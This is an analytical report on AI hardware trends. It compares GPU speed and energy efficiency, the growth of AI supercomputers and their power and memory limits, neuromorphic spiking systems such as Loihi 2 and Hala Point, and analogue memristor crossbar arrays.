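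Chips also got faster by using narrower number formats. Halving the number of bits lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations with similar circuitry. The H100 does about 1,000 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2,000 with 8-bit ones. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell, reaches 15,000 in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Tom's Hardware reports 35,000 for Rubin when training in the same format. Peak speed rose about 1,650-fold from the P100 at 16 bits to Rubin training at 4 bits, or 2.1 times a year. If each halving of the bits doubled the speed, growth without the narrower formats would have been about 1.8 times a year.

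These narrow formats cover a small range of values, so a model can lose accuracy. To limit this, the H100's designers measured the outputs of each layer and rescaled them to fit the 8-bit range. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that simple rounding fails because, in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few activations are often around 100 times larger than the rest. A scale wide enough for them leaves too few steps for the ordinary values. Engineers have found ways around this, but a 4-bit format can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

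Growth from specialised arithmetic may slow too. NVIDIA cannot repeat the gain from redesigning the P100 around matrix multiplication, and designers have less overhead left to remove once tensor cores fill much of a chip and reuse data heavily.

### Energy per operation

Dividing a chip's rated power by its peak speed gives an estimate of its energy per FLOP. The estimate includes the power used by memory in the GPU package, but it is optimistic because it assumes that the arithmetic units are always busy.

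| Chip | Peak 16-bit teraFLOP/s | Rated power (W) | Energy per FLOP (pJ) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 21.2 | 300 | 14.2 | 732 |
| V100 | 125 | 300 | 2.4 | 900 |
| A100 | 312 | 400 | 1.3 | 1,555 |
| H100 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.7 | 3,000 |

From the P100 to the H100, energy per FLOP fell 20-fold in six years, an efficiency gain of 65 per cent a year. The switch to tensor cores in the V100 accounted for a factor of six. From the V100 to the H100, efficiency rose 3.4-fold in five years, or 28 per cent a year. A forecaster who starts the trend at the P100 therefore assumes that advances as important as the tensor core will keep arriving.

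The slower rate is also well below the historical one. Katti and colleagues describe Koomey's law, the observation that the energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 1.57 years, or grew 56 per cent a year. They expect this trend to flatten as transistors approach the minimum energy they can use.

Comparisons with brain-inspired chips often overstate or understate the GPU's efficiency because of the number format. Katti and colleagues list the H100 at 5.65 trillion operations per second per watt. That figure is its 8-bit peak with "structured sparsity", which doubles the advertised rate by skipping two of every four weights after a developer has set them to zero. With all weights in use, the H100 does about 2.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, or 0.35 pJ per operation.

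The workload also matters, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) recommends reporting it together with the power of the whole platform.

### From one chip to the fleet

A developer who needs more compute can buy better chips or more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures these two sources of growth separately. It draws on data about roughly 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

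| Measure for leading AI supercomputers | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.6 |
| Power | 2.0 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 |
| FLOP/s per watt | 1.34 |
| FLOP/s per dollar of hardware | about 1.3 |

The last row divides the growth in performance by the growth in cost. The others come from the fitted trends.

The growth came equally from using more chips and using better ones, but the better chips also cost more and used more electricity. Power per chip rose by a factor of 1.25 a year, and cost per chip by about 1.2. AI chips in general improved by a factor of 1.38 a year at 16-bit precision, which is slower than the chips in the leading machines. This is probably because the builders of the largest machines choose the newest chips.

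Dividing 2.5 by 2.0 gives an efficiency trend of 1.25, lower than the fitted value of 1.34. Rounding explains most of the gap, since Pilz and colleagues also report that power doubled every 13 months, which is a factor of 1.9 a year and implies an efficiency gain of 1.32. The fitted value has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43, which includes the 1.28 for NVIDIA's own chips since the V100 and the 1.31 that Pilz and colleagues calculate for the most efficient scientific supercomputers from 2013 to 2023.

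Nearly all of this gain came from the chips. Data centres lose some electricity to cooling and voltage conversion, but operators had already cut these losses so far that further savings added less than 5 per cent a year. These losses can't fall below zero, so future efficiency gains must come mainly from hardware or from using it better.

On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about a third of the growth in these machines' performance, and additional power accounts for the rest. If the power available to the largest machine stopped growing, its performance would double every 28 months instead of every nine.

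Brain-inspired hardware also has to compete with GPUs that keep getting more efficient. If GPU systems continue to become 1.34 times as efficient each year, they will be ten times as efficient in about eight years. A brain-inspired chip that is ten times as efficient as today's GPUs but needs five years to reach the market would be only 2.3 times as efficient as the GPUs available by then.

These trends depend on the starting point. In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 V100s and a peak of 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In March 2025 it was Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, with 200,000 H100s and H200s and a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Between these two machines, performance grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and performance per watt by only 1.16. A fit to the top ten machines gives faster performance growth, 2.5 times a year,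 because Summit was far ahead of most machines of its time. The fit is the better guide because it doesn't rely on just two machines, but its growth rate shouldn't be treated as fixed.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and that their cost figures are within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 per cent of cases.

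The whole Colossus facility needs about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 pJ per FLOP at peak speed, roughly twice the H100's 0.7 pJ. The difference covers ordinary processors, network equipment, cooling and power conversion. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs reach 40 per cent of peak speed. At that rate, each FLOP would take about 3.8 pJ if the facility still drew its full 300 megawatts. A brain-inspired chip tested alone on a laboratory bench has none of this overhead.

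### Training compute and the stock of chips

The compute used for the largest training runs grew faster than the performance of the leading machines. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate by Sevilla and Roldan, of the research organisation Epoch AI, that this compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018 to 2024. Two changes account for that growth: the performance of the leading company-owned machines, measured in the fastest number format each supports, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, and developers let their runs last 1.4 times longer each year.

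Longer training runs are a temporary source of growth. If run length kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, a 100-day run would take about 540 days after five years, and the model would probably be out of date before it was finished. If run lengths stopped growing and the other trends continued, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3 a year.

At 40 per cent of peak performance, Colossus could do about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. It could train the earlier example model, with 100 billion weights, in 21 hours, whereas a thousand chips would need almost six months. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so developers could enlarge a single run without waiting for new hardware, although experiments used part of the spare capacity.

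A single machine is a small part of the world's AI compute. In March 2025, the American systems in the dataset had the combined performance of 850,000 H100s. They made up about three-quarters of the dataset's total, which was therefore equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. If the dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, the world then had the equivalent of roughly 6 to 11 million H100s, and Colossus accounted for between 2 and 4 per cent of that. A new kind of chip would have had to match the output of hundreds of thousands of GPUs to add even a few per cent, and it would have to match more now that the stock has grown.

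The number of chips increased as spending rose. Companies owned 40 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025. The performance of their leading machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities. The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Patel and Singh cite. That total includes spending on buildings and on computers that do no AI work.

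### Which limits now bind

If the trends in the dataset continued to June 2030, the leading machine would have two million chips and perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. It would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money. They expected power to be the main constraint, since no existing industrial site uses that much. Developers could spread a training run across several sites, which would ease the strain on any one grid but wouldn't reduce the total electricity needed.

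Forecasts suggest that data centres' electricity use will grow more slowly than the power demand of the leading machines has. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and AI-focused facilities to triple their use. Tripling in five years means growing 1.25 times a year, while the power demand of the leading machines has doubled each year. If efficiency across the AI fleet also improved 1.34 times a year, the fleet's total compute would rise about 13-fold by 2030. The leading machine's compute, growing 2.5 times a year, would rise almost 100-fold. Both projections can hold only if the leading machines take a much larger share of the fleet, or if efficiency improves faster than it has.

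A shortage of high-bandwidth memory emerged in 2025, and the Agency expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. This weakens the earlier judgement by Pilz and colleagues that chip supply would suffice. Newer GPUs also need more of this memory. The P100 had 16 gigabytes, the H100 has 80, and Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each have 288. The memory in 100 H100s would equip only about 28 Rubins, although each Rubin performs far more computation.

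Memory bandwidth still limits decode, and a chip now has to process more tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy. In the simplest case, the P100 had to use each fetched weight for about 29 tokens. The H100 has to use each weight for about 330, and Rubin for about 570, at its 4-bit inference peak of 50,000 teraFLOP/s and 22 terabytes per second. NVIDIA has increased bandwidth 30-fold since 2016, but arithmetic throughput has grown much faster, which has made the memory bottleneck worse.

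Processing many users' tokens together solves only part of this problem. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a "key-value cache" and reads them again for each new token it generates. Each conversation has its own cache, so the chip can't share these reads between users. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, needs 140 gigabytes for the weights and 43 gigabytes for the cache of one conversation of 128,000 tokens. Ten such conversations need about three times as much memory for their caches as for the weights.

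Some discussions exaggerate how much energy better memory could save. Patel and Singh use the common figure of 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for fetching 64 bits from external memory, which comes from estimates for 45-nanometre chips. Lemieux and Overton give 350 pJ for high-bandwidth memory, between a quarter and a seventh as much. A new device should have to use less energy than the memory data centres buy now, rather than memory from 15 years ago.

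Some buyers are short of high-bandwidth memory rather than electricity, and they need a chip that works without that memory. Brain-inspired hardware could in principle help with both shortages, but a chip that saves energy and still depends on scarce memory wouldn't let manufacturers ship more chips.

### What the next chips promise

NVIDIA plans to keep raising speed quickly. In insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang promises a new generation every year and says that Vera Rubin has five times the AI compute of the current Grace Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin is 5 times as fast as Blackwell for inference and 3.5 times as fast for training. Against Blackwell Ultra, which reaches 15,000 teraFLOP/s, Rubin is 3.3 times as fast for inference and 2.3 times as fast for training. The number of transistors rose by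 a factor of only 1.6, so much of the improvement must again come from how Rubin uses them.

A chip with a higher peak speed may not use less energy, because it may also draw more power. Its speedup on real work may also differ from its gain in peak speed. For example, Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.75 times that of Blackwell Ultra, so bandwidth-limited decode should run about 2.75 times as fast, rather than 3.3 or 5 times.

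Some of the promised gains come from connecting a whole rack of GPUs so that they can act as a single accelerator. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, connects 72 Rubin GPUs in this way. NVIDIA claims that the system can train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell needs. Models of this type are a favourable case, and the reduction may not carry over to others.

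NVIDIA also offers racks of Groq 3 chips to work alongside Rubin on inference. Groq's earlier chips had too little on-chip memory, but pairing such chips with GPUs lets a data centre use each for the work that suits it. If this works well, conventional hardware will improve most in decode, which is also where brain-inspired designs could help most.

Katti and colleagues cite a projection that processors will have a trillion transistors, about three times as many as Rubin has, by the first half of the 2030s. At the growth rate of the past decade, NVIDIA would reach that number around 2030. If density kept growing by 26 per cent a year, it would increase 2.5-fold by then, and the rest of the increase would have to come from putting more silicon in each package.

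## Tracing the growth of digital spiking systems

Intel's largest spiking computer had 100 million neurons in 2020, and its successor had 1.15 billion in 2024. The neuron count grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, faster than transistor counts in NVIDIA's GPUs, which grew by a factor of 1.4 a year over the past decade. But the machines' synapse capacity rose by only about 30 per cent over those four years. Synapses store a network's weights, so synapse capacity is a better guide than neuron count to which AI models such a machine could run.

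### How Loihi 2 handles a spike

Intel launched Loihi 2, a research chip, in 2021. According to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, the chip has up to 128 neuron cores, connected by a mesh of wires and small routers. Each core stores the state of its neurons and the weights of the synapses leading to them in 192 kilobytes of memory beside its arithmetic circuits. Six ordinary microprocessors on the chip load the network and translate data into spikes and back. The chip has no external memory.

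The cores work in time steps. During a step, spikes arrive at a core as small packets of data, and the core uses the address in each packet to find the synapses that the spike reaches. It reads each synapse's weight and adds it to a running total for the receiving neuron. Each addition is one synaptic operation. If a spike reaches 100 neurons in the core, the core reads only those 100 weights.

For each of its neurons in turn, the core then fetches the stored state, runs a short program and writes the new state back. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the program applies the update rule given earlier, with the running total as the input. If the neuron fires, the program sends a spike as a packet, which the routers pass from core to core or over a link to another chip. Once all the cores have finished, the next step begins. The shortest steps take less than 200 nanoseconds.

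A leaky neuron normally needs this update even if no spike has reached it, because its voltage is still fading. The absence of spikes therefore saves synaptic operations, but some work remains. Some designs also save power between spikes. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester explains in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that his group's systems put processors to sleep when no spikes are coming in.

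A spike on the first Loihi signaled only that a neuron had fired, but a Loihi 2 spike can also carry a whole number of up to 32 bits, usually 8, which multiplies the weight of each synapse it reaches. This reintroduces the multiplication that spiking networks were supposed to avoid, although Intel considers the extra energy negligible at 8 bits. It also lets the chip run "sigma-delta" networks, which compute the same kind of values as a conventional network but send a spike only to update a value that has changed significantly.

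Packets need addresses because the neurons share wires. A brain has a separate fibre for each neuron's output, but a chip can't grow new wires after it leaves the factory. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025), a tutorial on digital spiking chips, compares ways of storing the addresses. IBM's TrueNorth stored one 26-bit address for each neuron, so a neuron could send packets to only one core. SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, stores routing tables in its routers, which can copy a packet and send it in several directions. Such tables take up memory that could otherwise hold weights. In NeuronFlow, a commercial design, they occupy about a quarter of the memory.

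### Many neurons, one circuit

A Loihi 2 core can hold up to 8,192 neurons, which take turns on the same arithmetic circuits. This time-multiplexing works because electronic circuits are much faster than biological neurons. Yousefzadeh notes that designers can save area by making each circuit serve more neurons, though this makes the chip somewhat slower and less energy-efficient. The chip's million neurons are sets of stored numbers, 8,192 in each of its 128 cores. A neuron count therefore mainly measures how many neuron states fit in memory, and it can't be used as the node count when calculating computational activity.

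The physical nodes are transistors. Loihi 2 has 2.3 billion of them on 31 mm², or 74 million per mm². This density is ordinary for a modern chip and slightly higher than the A100's 66 million per mm².

Comparing the two generations of Loihi shows how far a neuron count can rise without a matching change in the hardware.

| Per chip | Loihi | Loihi 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Intel 14 nm | Intel 4 | – |
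| Area (mm²) | 60 | 31 | 0.5× |
| Transistors (billions) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.1× |
| Memory per core (kilobytes) | 208 | 192 | 0.9× |
| Maximum neurons | 128,000 | 1 million | 8× |
| Maximum synapses (millions) | 128 | 120 | 0.9× |

At Loihi 2's launch, Intel advertised up to 15 times greater "resource density". Neurons per square millimetre rose 15-fold, but synapses per square millimetre rose only 1.8-fold. The newer process raised transistor density by a factor of about 2.1, which explains part of the gain in neuron density. The remaining factor of seven came mostly from using memory more efficiently. The first Loihi reserved 24 bytes for every neuron, while Loihi 2 lets programmers choose the amount, and its most common neuron model needs only a quarter as much.

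Even the count of 120 million synapses is generous. Each of the 128 cores has at most 128 kilobytes for synapses, which leaves about 1.1 bits per synapse. With 8-bit weights, the chip has room for about 17 million. Intel reaches higher effective numbers through compression, for example by storing a repeated pattern of connections once or generating random connections from a single seed. Either method would help little with a language model, because training gives most of its weights their own values.

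### From Neurogrid to Darwin Monkey

The table below lists large spiking systems in order of their appearance where the year is known. Dashes again mark unconfirmed figures.

| System | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Chips | Process | Chip area (mm²) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid | – | 1 million | – | – | – | – | – |
| TrueNorth | – | 67 million | – | – | – | – | – |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 1 billion | – | – | – | – | 100 kW |
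| Pohoiki Springs | 2020 | 100 million | 98 billion | 768 | Intel 14 nm | 60 | under 500 W |
| Hala Point | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 1,152 | Intel 4 | 31 | up to 2,600 W |
| SpiNNaker2 in Dresden | 2025 | 5 billion | – | 35,000 | 22 nm | – | – |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | 960 | – | – | about 2,000 W |

The counts for Neurogrid and TrueNorth come from the timeline in Kudithipudi and colleagues. Neurogrid, built at Stanford University, was only partly digital. It used analogue circuits for its neurons and digital messages for its spikes.

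Sources give different neuron counts for SpiNNaker. Kudithipudi and colleagues put the most neurons implemented on it so far at 235 million. AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip* lists a billion neurons and a power draw of 100 kilowatts. The machine has more than a million small ARM processors and has been running in Manchester since 2018, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. Those processors could hold a billion neurons at about 1,000 each.

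Intel's two large research systems are Pohoiki Springs, built from Loihi chips, and Hala Point, built from Loihi 2 chips. The synapse figure for Pohoiki Springs is the maximum number of synapses per chip multiplied by its 768 chips.

Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, consists of 15 servers with 64 Darwin-III chips each. Zhejiang University, which built it, says each chip supports more than 2.35 million neurons and more than 100 million synapses. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), relaying a Chinese news agency's report, gives a total of over 100 billion synapses. The university says the machine runs a "brain-inspired" version of the language model DeepSeek, but gives no model size, speed or accuracy.

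Intel likens Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain, and Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's approaches a macaque's. These comparisons hold only for the number of neurons. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with about 7,000 in the brain. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, Hala Point could hold about 18 million neurons.

### Ten billion neurons by 2026

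In January 2025, Kudithipudi and colleagues wrote that they expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons to be available by 2026. The largest machine with a well-supported neuron count, in Dresden, has about half that many.

Its builder, the German company SpiNNcloud, uses the SpiNNaker2 chip, a successor to the Manchester design with 152 ARM cores. eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* reports the company's calculation that 48 chips per board, 90 boards per rack and eight racks give 5.25 million cores, enough for about 5 billion neurons at 1,000 per core. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) confirms the 35,000 chips and more than five million cores. The university's abstract for a NEST Conference talk, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025), gives a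 capacity of up to 5 billion neurons in real time.

Some sources give larger numbers for the same machine. A SpiNNcloud text published by HPCwire lists at least 10 billion neurons, while a nearly identical text from Silicon Saxony lists at least 5 billion. The core count supports the 5 billion figure.

Researchers at Leipzig University were using SpiNNcloud's machine by November 2025, as Grimm (2025) reports in *Inspired by the brain*. It has 4,320 chips and 656,640 cores, an eighth as many as Dresden's machine. At 1,000 neurons per core, it can hold 0.66 billion neurons. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) gives a much higher figure for SpiNNcloud's server system, "a minimum of 10.5 billion neurons", and BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) applies it to the Leipzig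 installation. Reaching that figure would take about 16,000 neurons per core.

The larger figure almost certainly describes the biggest system SpiNNcloud sells, which has 1,440 boards and therefore 10.5 million cores. At 1,000 neurons per core, that makes 10.5 billion neurons. MedPath's *Brain-Inspired Supercomputer Deployed at Leipzig University to Accelerate AI-Driven Drug Discovery* likewise mentions 10 million processors alongside the 10.5 billion neurons.

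The expectation came true in the sense that a buyer could order such a system before the review appeared in print. eeNews Europe described the offer a month after Hala Point's launch in April 2024. As of October 2026, however, no working system of this kind has been confirmed. Building one would only require connecting a second Dresden machine to the first, so the obstacle is finding a customer rather than making a better chip.

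An earlier prediction was more accurate. In October 2020, Intel said Sandia National Laboratories in the United States would receive a system that could exceed a billion neurons. The system, Hala Point, arrived in early 2024 with 1.15 billion neurons.

### What grew between Pohoiki Springs and Hala Point

Intel announced Pohoiki Springs in March 2020, with 100 million neurons and power use of under 500 watts. Hala Point followed in April 2024 with 11.5 times as many neurons, which is growth of 1.84 times a year over about four years. It has 1.5 times as many chips and 7.7 times as many neurons on each. Most of the growth therefore came from putting more neurons on each chip, which depended heavily on giving each neuron less memory, as the comparison of the two Loihi chips showed.

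Zhejiang University's machines grew at almost the same pace. Darwin Mouse had just over 100 million neurons in September 2020 and Darwin Monkey had over 2 billion five years later, an increase by a factor of about 1.8 each year. The size of the largest machine of any kind grew much more slowly. SpiNNaker could already hold a billion neurons in 2018, and the Dresden machine reached 5 billion in 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.26 each year. A forecaster who starts with Pohoiki Springs would miss that SpiNNaker was already larger.

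Energy efficiency improved less than neuron count. Pohoiki Springs had at least 200,000 neurons per watt and Hala Point has about 440,000, a 2.2-fold gain over four years, or 1.22-fold a year. The two power figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an operating level and the other is a maximum. If Pohoiki Springs used 300 watts, as AnandTech reports, the gain is 1.3-fold.

Neurons per watt also leaves out speed. Intel claims up to 12 times higher performance for Hala Point than for its predecessor. Power rose 5.2-fold, so performance per watt rose by up to 2.3 times, close to the gain in neurons per watt. GPU-based supercomputers improved by 1.34 times a year, or 3.2 times over four years. On these figures the spiking systems fell behind, even though Intel moved to a much newer manufacturing process.

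Synapse capacity grew only modestly. Hala Point could hold 128 billion synapses, up from 98 billion in the earlier machine, but this 30 per cent increase required 50 per cent more chips. Total memory in the neuron cores rose by a similar proportion, from 21 to 28 gigabytes. By comparison, a single Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

This limits the models that would fit. The earlier example model, with 100 billion weights, would need about 6,000 Loihi 2 chips at 8 bits per weight, more than five Hala Points. Those chips would use as much silicon as about 230 H100s, whereas two H100s have enough memory for the same weights. Intel acknowledges in its description of Loihi 2 that larger workloads need more chips because the design doesn't use external memory, and that the technology's economic viability depends on making the chips much denser.

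A new generation of chips could change this, but Intel has been slow to produce one. A July 2026 copy of Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* lists Loihi 2 and Hala Point but no successor. In the five years after Loihi 2's launch, NVIDIA brought out the H100, Blackwell and Rubin. In an August 2026 review of AI accelerators, Patel and Singh judge neuromorphic computing promising but not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest language models.

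### Hala Point's activity and energy per operation

Loihi 2's neuron cores are asynchronous, meaning that each circuit starts when its input is ready instead of waiting for a clock. There is no clock rate to multiply by transistor density, so the fairest way to estimate activity is to count synaptic operations. Intel says Hala Point can process over 380 trillion of these per second, using 8-bit values. Spread over 128 billion synapses:

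3.8 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1.28 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3,000 updates per synapse per second

The 1,152 chips have a combined area of about 35,700 mm², so each square millimetre has 3.6 million synapses and an activity of about 10¹⁰ Hz. That activity is about 14 times the earlier estimate for the synapses beneath a square millimetre of cortex, which used an average rate of 1 Hz. The cortex has about 200 times as many synapses in the same area, but they are far slower.

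Dividing maximum power by the peak rate gives the energy per synaptic operation:

2,600 W ÷ 3.8 × 10¹⁴ per second ≈ 6.8 pJ

One synaptic operation with a graded spike involves reading a weight, multiplying it and adding the product. An H100 running at its 8-bit peak uses about 0.7 pJ per multiply-add, a tenth of what Hala Point uses per synaptic operation, but only by using each fetched weight many times. Based on the memory figures given earlier, fetching an 8-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes 28 to 93 pJ. If the GPU uses each weight only once, it needs roughly 4 to 14 times as much energy as Hala Point. The two use equal energy when each fetch serves about 5 to 15 tokens, not counting any operations the spiking chip can skip.

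The 6.8 pJ figure is rough. It includes all the machine's power, some of which goes to updating neurons and running over 2,300 conventional processors, so a synaptic operation alone must take less. But Intel doesn't say whether Hala Point reaches its peak rate and its maximum power on the same workload. Event-driven hardware saves energy when activity is low, so real workloads would rarely reach the peak rate. Because the machine draws some power regardless of activity, a light load would use less power in total but more energy per operation. If, purely for illustration, 1,000 of the 2,600 watts were fixed and the rest scaled with the rate, the machine would draw 1,160 watts at a tenth of the peak rate and use about 31 pJ per operation.

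Communication between chips is another limit. At the peak rate and 110 synapses per neuron, Hala Point would send about 3.4 trillion spikes per second. Its links between chips carry 5 terabytes per second, or about 1.5 bytes per spike. If each packet takes four bytes, little more than a third of the spikes could leave their chip. Loihi 2 can reduce this traffic by sending one packet to a distant chip and copying it there, but the network still has to keep most of its connections local. According to Intel, congestion on the links between chips already limited applications on Pohoiki Springs.

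Intel also advertises an efficiency of 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, or 0.067 pJ per operation. This is a hundredth of the 6.8 pJ figure because the operations are counted differently. Intel's engineers tested a network of 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons each, with 90 per cent of the connections removed and only 10 per cent of the neurons active. Only about 1 per cent of the original connections therefore required any computation. The advertised total of 20,000 trillion operations per second is over 50 times the machine's peak rate of synaptic operations, so it must include operations that the chips skipped.

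If each original connection counts as two operations, every synaptic operation performed is counted as 200. Each one then actually uses 0.067 pJ × 200, or about 13 pJ, roughly twice the estimate from peak figures. Skipping operations is a legitimate way to save energy if the network still gives good answers, but this test couldn't show whether it did, because the input was random noise. The test also used only 30 million neurons, less than 3 per cent of the advertised capacity.

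One spiking chip's energy per operation does not apply to the whole family. In results Yousefzadeh lists for a fully connected network, the first Loihi used 372 microjoules per inference and SpiNNaker2 used 7.1, about a fiftieth as much, even though SpiNNaker2 is made with an older manufacturing process.

Running a large spiking machine efficiently also requires programs designed for it. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, lead researcher Craig Vineyard says his team has been developing algorithms for Hala Point because no system of that size existed before. He expects neuromorphic systems to take over subsidiary tasks in supercomputers, but not to replace all conventional processing.

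## Assessing analogue memory arrays and self-assembled nanowire networks

Spiking chips such as Loihi 2 keep their weights close to the arithmetic circuits but still read each weight out of memory before using it. An analogue memory array skips that step, because the device that stores a weight also multiplies by it. Self-assembled nanowire networks also compute with the devices that store their state, but they have no regular grid, so they are easy to build and very hard to control.

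### Multiplying with a 2×2 crossbar

Engineers call the grid in an analogue memory array a crossbar. Each memristor in the grid multiplies voltage by conductance, following Ohm's law, and each column adds the resulting currents, following Kirchhoff's current law (Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues, 2026, *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*).

Suppose the inputs are 0.2 volts on row 1 and 0.1 volts on row 2, and the four devices have these conductances in microsiemens (µS):

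| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.2 V) | 10 | 40 |
| Row 2 (0.1 V) | 30 | 20 |

The currents at the bottom of the columns, in microamperes (µA), are:

I₁ = 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 µA

I₂ = 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 10 µA

These are the two numbers a processor would get by multiplying the input vector by the weight matrix. All four currents flow at once, so the answer is ready as soon as they settle. A conductance can't be negative, so engineers store a signed weight in devices on two columns and subtract one current from the other.

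An array with 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiply-adds in one step because every crossing has its own device. A larger array takes the same time but needs more devices and draws more total current. A matrix too large for one array has to be split among several, and digital circuits then add up the partial results.

### What real arrays lose

The rest of the computer is digital, so every input and output has to be converted between digital and analogue form. *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) describes the usual sequence. A converter turns the digital inputs into voltages, typically one bit at a time, so an 8-bit input can take eight cycles. The array multiplies and sums, a second converter turns each column's current back into a number, and digital circuits combine the results. The output converters are so large that several columns usually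 share one. If eight columns share a converter, the array has to wait for eight readings.

These converters often take up to 60 per cent of the energy and nearly 80 per cent of the area of such accelerators, according to the same paper. At 60 per cent, even memory devices that used no energy would cut total energy use by a factor of less than 1.7.

Lower-resolution converters lose information. If 256 rows each carry a 1-bit input and each device holds one of 32 levels, a column's sum can be anything from 0 to 7,936. Telling all those values apart takes a 13-bit converter, although each weight has only five bits. Designers usually use converters with fewer bits and accept a less precise result.

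Long wires cause a different error. Wire has resistance, so devices far from the driver receive less voltage than they should. In a row of 20 µS devices with, for illustration, one ohm of wire between neighbours, the last of 100 devices receives about 9 per cent too little voltage, and the last of 200 about 30 per cent too little. This is one reason engineers build many medium-sized arrays instead of one large one. In arrays without a transistor at each crossing, current also leaks through neighbouring devices along unintended "sneak paths".

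Sadoun and colleagues put the typical spread in resistance at 5 to 30 per cent, both between devices and between successive writes to the same device, and they consider variation between devices the most stubborn obstacle. If the 40 µS device in the example came out at 44 µS, the second column would read 10.8 µA instead of 10 µA. Independent errors partly cancel in a long column, but so do the positive and negative products being summed, so the error can remain large relative to the result.

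Stored weights can also change after writing. A phase-change memristor stores a weight in a material that is partly crystalline and partly glassy. The glassy part slowly relaxes and conducts less, which engineers usually model as:

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

With ν = 0.05, a conductance measured one second after writing falls by about 43 per cent within a day. Devices drift by different amounts, and scaling up the chip's outputs can correct only the drift they share.

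Writing weights to the devices is the main obstacle to training. According to Sadoun and colleagues, typical metal-oxide memristors survive 10⁶ to 10⁹ write cycles, so a training run with a million updates could wear out the weakest. A device with 16 levels also can't record the tiny changes that each training step makes to a weight. Sadoun and colleagues list an experiment in which training with analogue memory matched the usual accuracy, so these limits don't always prevent accurate training. For now, however, analogue arrays suit inference, where the weights stay fixed.

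Even inference includes work that doesn't suit analogue memory arrays. A language model using its key-value cache multiplies new values by values it calculated moments earlier, so an array would have to rewrite its devices constantly.

### Density, speed and energy of recent arrays

The densest array so far comes from IBM and the memory maker Micron. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip of ordinary logic circuits bonded face to face with a wafer of flash memory, which has dozens of stacked tiers of storage devices. Each weight uses four flash devices. The table's figures come from the paper's comparison of recent chips, with energy converted to picojoules.

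| Array | Year | Weights per mm² | Time per multiplication | Energy per operation (pJ) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change (IBM's HERMES) | 2023 | 28,000 | 133 ns | 0.10 | 2.7% |
| Resistive memory | 2025 | 3,900 | 576 ns | 0.05 | about 7% |
| Stacked flash | 2026 | 4.8 million | 360 ns | 0.24 | 4.1% |
| SRAM, fully digital | 2026 | 137,000 | 1.3 ns | 0.016 | none beyond 8-bit rounding |

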